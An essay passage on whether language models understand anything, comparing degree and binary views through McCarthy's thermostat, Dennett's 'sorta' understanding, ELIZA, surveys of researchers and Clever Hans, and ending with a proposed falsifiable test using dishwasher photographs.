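Suppose two models get the same total score on a test. One partly understands everything it is asked about, while the other understands some things well and the rest not at all, as someone with a binary view of understanding would expect. Only sorting the questions by kind would tell them apart. The first model would score about 80% on each kind, while the second would score about 95% on some and 50% on others. The mistakes in Google's test of easy questions were bunched together, which looks more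 like the second pattern, although that test doesn't show whether the models were guessing.

As evidence, differences between people have the same weakness. Van Dijk, who also thinks that thought is a continuum, mentions that someone who excels at logic may be a terrible composer. That could be a matter of degree, or it could mean that the person has one ability and lacks another. He also recommends recording how confident a model is, because we learn more from knowing that it gave a wrong answer with 51% confidence than from knowing only that it was wrong. This is good advice about testing, but degrees of confidence aren't degrees of understanding, since a person can be 51% sure that it rained last Tuesday and still understand what rain is.

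The network that learned clock arithmetic is better evidence for the view that understanding comes in degrees, because its rule formed gradually. Keller and Eisenmann conclude only that it is too early to dismiss the possibility that language models understand, and their argument supports that conclusion.

### Did ELIZA understand a little?

If understanding decreases gradually from people to simpler systems, it is hard to see why ELIZA should have none. When a user wrote a sentence about "everybody", ELIZA's question about who in particular they were thinking of usually fit. Perhaps ELIZA understood such sentences very slightly.

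John McCarthy, who had reviewed Weizenbaum's book critically, wrote in a 1979 paper on ascribing mental qualities to machines that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle later recalled asking him which beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy replied that it had three: it's too hot in here, it's too cold in here, and it's just right in here. He thought that describing thermostats this way was legitimate, though not necessary for understanding them, and that such a simple case made it clearer what we are doing when we attribute beliefs to anything.

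Searle found McCarthy's claim that thermostats have beliefs absurd. In his paper on the Chinese room, he wrote that McCarthy was asking us to accept that a hunk of metal on the wall has beliefs in the same sense as our spouses and children. Searle thought that any study of the mind has to start from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that doesn't distinguish between them has failed.

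The ridicule works against the claim that a thermostat believes things exactly as a child does, but less well against the claim that a thermostat has something in common with a believer, though perhaps not much. A thermostat has a part whose state changes with the temperature of the room, and that part turns the heating on and off. A brick on the same wall gets warmer and cooler too, but it doesn't control anything, so McCarthy's standard doesn't attribute beliefs to everything.

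Dennett said that a simple part of a mind or a machine "sorta" believes or "sorta" understands. In his view, a person's full understanding is built out of parts that only sorta understand, which are built out of parts that do so even less. He compared this with evolution. Mammals evolved through a long series of animals that were sorta mammals, with no fact about which mammal came first, so mammals need not have existed forever even though every mammal has a mammal for a mother. He also gave the example of a small child who says "Daddy is a doctor". She knows that he helps sick people but doesn't know about medical school or licences, and there may be no precise age at which she comes to understand what she is saying.

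Dennett's comparison is a good answer to anyone who demands an exact point where understanding begins, but it doesn't follow that everything understands a little. There was no first mammal, yet trilobites were not mammals to any degree. Likewise, some things can clearly lack understanding even if there is no exact point where it begins.

Whether ELIZA belongs on the same scale as language models and people depends on what a system must have to be on it. Weizenbaum's test was whether the system can draw valid conclusions from what it is told. Shrager similarly describes interpretation as assigning meaning to an experience in a way that allows one to draw inferences from it, and says that ELIZA had no machinery for this, as Weizenbaum knew. When a user told the program that her boyfriend had made her come there, one could conclude that she had a boyfriend, that he wanted her there, and that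 she might not have come otherwise. ELIZA could draw none of these conclusions and could only put her words back into a sentence.

So ELIZA's understanding of the boyfriend was zero by this standard. It was also zero on both of the main accounts of understanding, since ELIZA had no internal model of boyfriends and couldn't answer questions about them. In one respect ELIZA did worse than the thermostat, because it responded to the word "unhappy" whether or not the user was unhappy, while the thermostat's state at least depends on how warm the room is.

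Even if ELIZA sorta understood something else, such as English pronouns, that would cover only a handful of words and wouldn't support the idea that it understood its users slightly. It correctly turned "my father" into "your father", but it also handled pronouns badly enough to produce HELLO FROM THERE I FUN PROGRAM I.

Weizenbaum's 1967 program is a harder case, because it drew a valid conclusion about the area of a globe. If drawing such conclusions is enough for understanding, the program understood a tiny amount about the areas of a few shapes. Whether it did is open to reasonable argument, but DOCTOR, which was also called ELIZA, clearly understood nothing.

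### Are language models as lost as ELIZA?

In a footnote to his 2024 paper, Shrager put language models much closer to ELIZA. He wrote that they appear to understand for a short while, but that when someone takes the conversation in a new direction or refers back to an earlier part of it, the models are "essentially as lost as ELIZA" and produce grammatical confabulation.

One way to check this is to talk about other things for a while and then ask, "What did I tell you about my father?" DOCTOR would print a stock reply about families because it can't use what the user said about her father to answer. A language model can, because her earlier sentences are still in its context window.

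Having the words available doesn't guarantee that the model will use them well, so the results of long conversations matter more. The judges in Jones and Bergen's Turing tests could change the subject, and longer conversations helped them spot ELIZA but not LLaMa-3.1 with a persona. If language models had been as lost as ELIZA after a few turns, the extra time should have helped the judges spot LLaMa-3.1 too. That model came out only a few months after Shrager made his remark. People now use models for work that takes hours and depends throughout on what the models were told at the start.

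The comparison with ELIZA still partly holds. Models sometimes contradict what they wrote earlier, as in Mitchell's example of the short story, and text that has dropped out of the context window is gone unless the system has saved it elsewhere. But these are lapses in something that models can usually do and ELIZA could not do at all.

Shrager's paper also gives a reason not to put ELIZA and language models on one scale. He writes that neural networks do interpret, although the structures and processes of interpretation are spread out in them, and that ELIZA did not. If interpretation is the core of intelligence, as he puts it in a heading, then a language model has some of what ELIZA lacked entirely, even if the model uses it badly.

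### What researchers have said in surveys

In the middle of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, a team of language researchers surveyed 480 of their colleagues. They asked whether some model trained only on text, with enough data and computing power, could understand natural language "in some non-trivial sense", and 51% said yes. The share rose to 67% for models that also learn from other sources, such as images.

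Philosophers had leaned the other way on a related question. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 67% of those who answered said that the system in Searle's Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese, and 18% said that it does.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the language researchers were considering what some future model might do, while the philosophers were considering an imaginary man with a rulebook. Both surveys are also dated, since no participant had used a modern chatbot. The survey of language researchers also offered no way to say how much a model might understand, so researchers could agree whether they thought such a model would grasp grammar and little else or expected it to understand everything.

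### Can "to some degree" be false?

One could object that "in some non-trivial sense" and "to some extent" are too easy to satisfy. If a model proves a theorem, it understands to some degree. If it then can't find the right button on a dishwasher, it still understands to some degree, only a smaller one. We don't learn much about the model from a claim that fits any result.

The claim that a language model understands to some degree has some content, because the same claim about ELIZA is false if the argument about the boyfriend is right. Bender and Searle would deny that it is true of language models. But the claim is very weak, and its defenders can keep lowering the degree to avoid admitting that they were wrong.

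The case of Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s, shows how to test for understanding more reliably. Hans answered sums such as 14 plus 12 by tapping his hoof, and many scientists believed that he could calculate. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that the psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested Hans when the horse couldn't see the questioner, and again when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans failed both times, because he had been relying on small signs in people's faces when he reached the right number.

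Pfungst's test refuted the idea that Hans understood arithmetic a little. Someone could have defended that idea before the test, since Hans got most of his sums right and even good pupils make mistakes. The test removed the other explanation for his success by making sure that nobody in front of him knew the answer. A horse that understood a little arithmetic should still have got the easiest sums right. Mitchell mentions an AI system that did well on questions about scientific diagrams and still did well when researchers took the diagrams away, so its success didn't come from understanding them.

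It can be just as easy to flatly deny that language models understand. Trott calls one version of this denial axiomatic rejection. If language models by definition can't understand, then any test they pass must be a bad test. To translate "The police denied the protestors a permit because they feared violence" into French, one has to know whether "they" means the police or the protestors, because the two take different pronouns. Bender writes that getting this right in general requires understanding the text's meaning, though surface patterns can approximate it. Unless she says how good an approximation would have to be to change her mind, no number of correct translations could count against her claim. Trott does credit Bender and Koller with naming things that would help ground a model's words, which Searle never did for his room.

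He wants both sides to commit in advance to what would count as evidence. Defenders of the degree view would have to name the system, what it is supposed to understand and what it is being compared with, and describe a result that would show the claim to be wrong. "This model understands appliances to some degree" meets none of these requirements, but a test could disprove the claim that "this model can use a photograph of an unfamiliar dishwasher to work out which of two red buttons the instructions mean."

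To test it, researchers could show the model photographs of 40 machines it can't have seen before, each with two red buttons. A model that guessed would get about 20 right, and would get 26 or more only about 4% of the time. They would then repeat the questions without the photographs, in case the wording gave the answers away, and swap the buttons in some of the pictures to see whether the answers changed. If the model scored 35 with the photographs and 21 without them, researchers could fairly say that it understands something about dishwashers, and roughly how much. If it scored 35 both times, it would, like the horse, be picking up the answers from the way the questions were asked.
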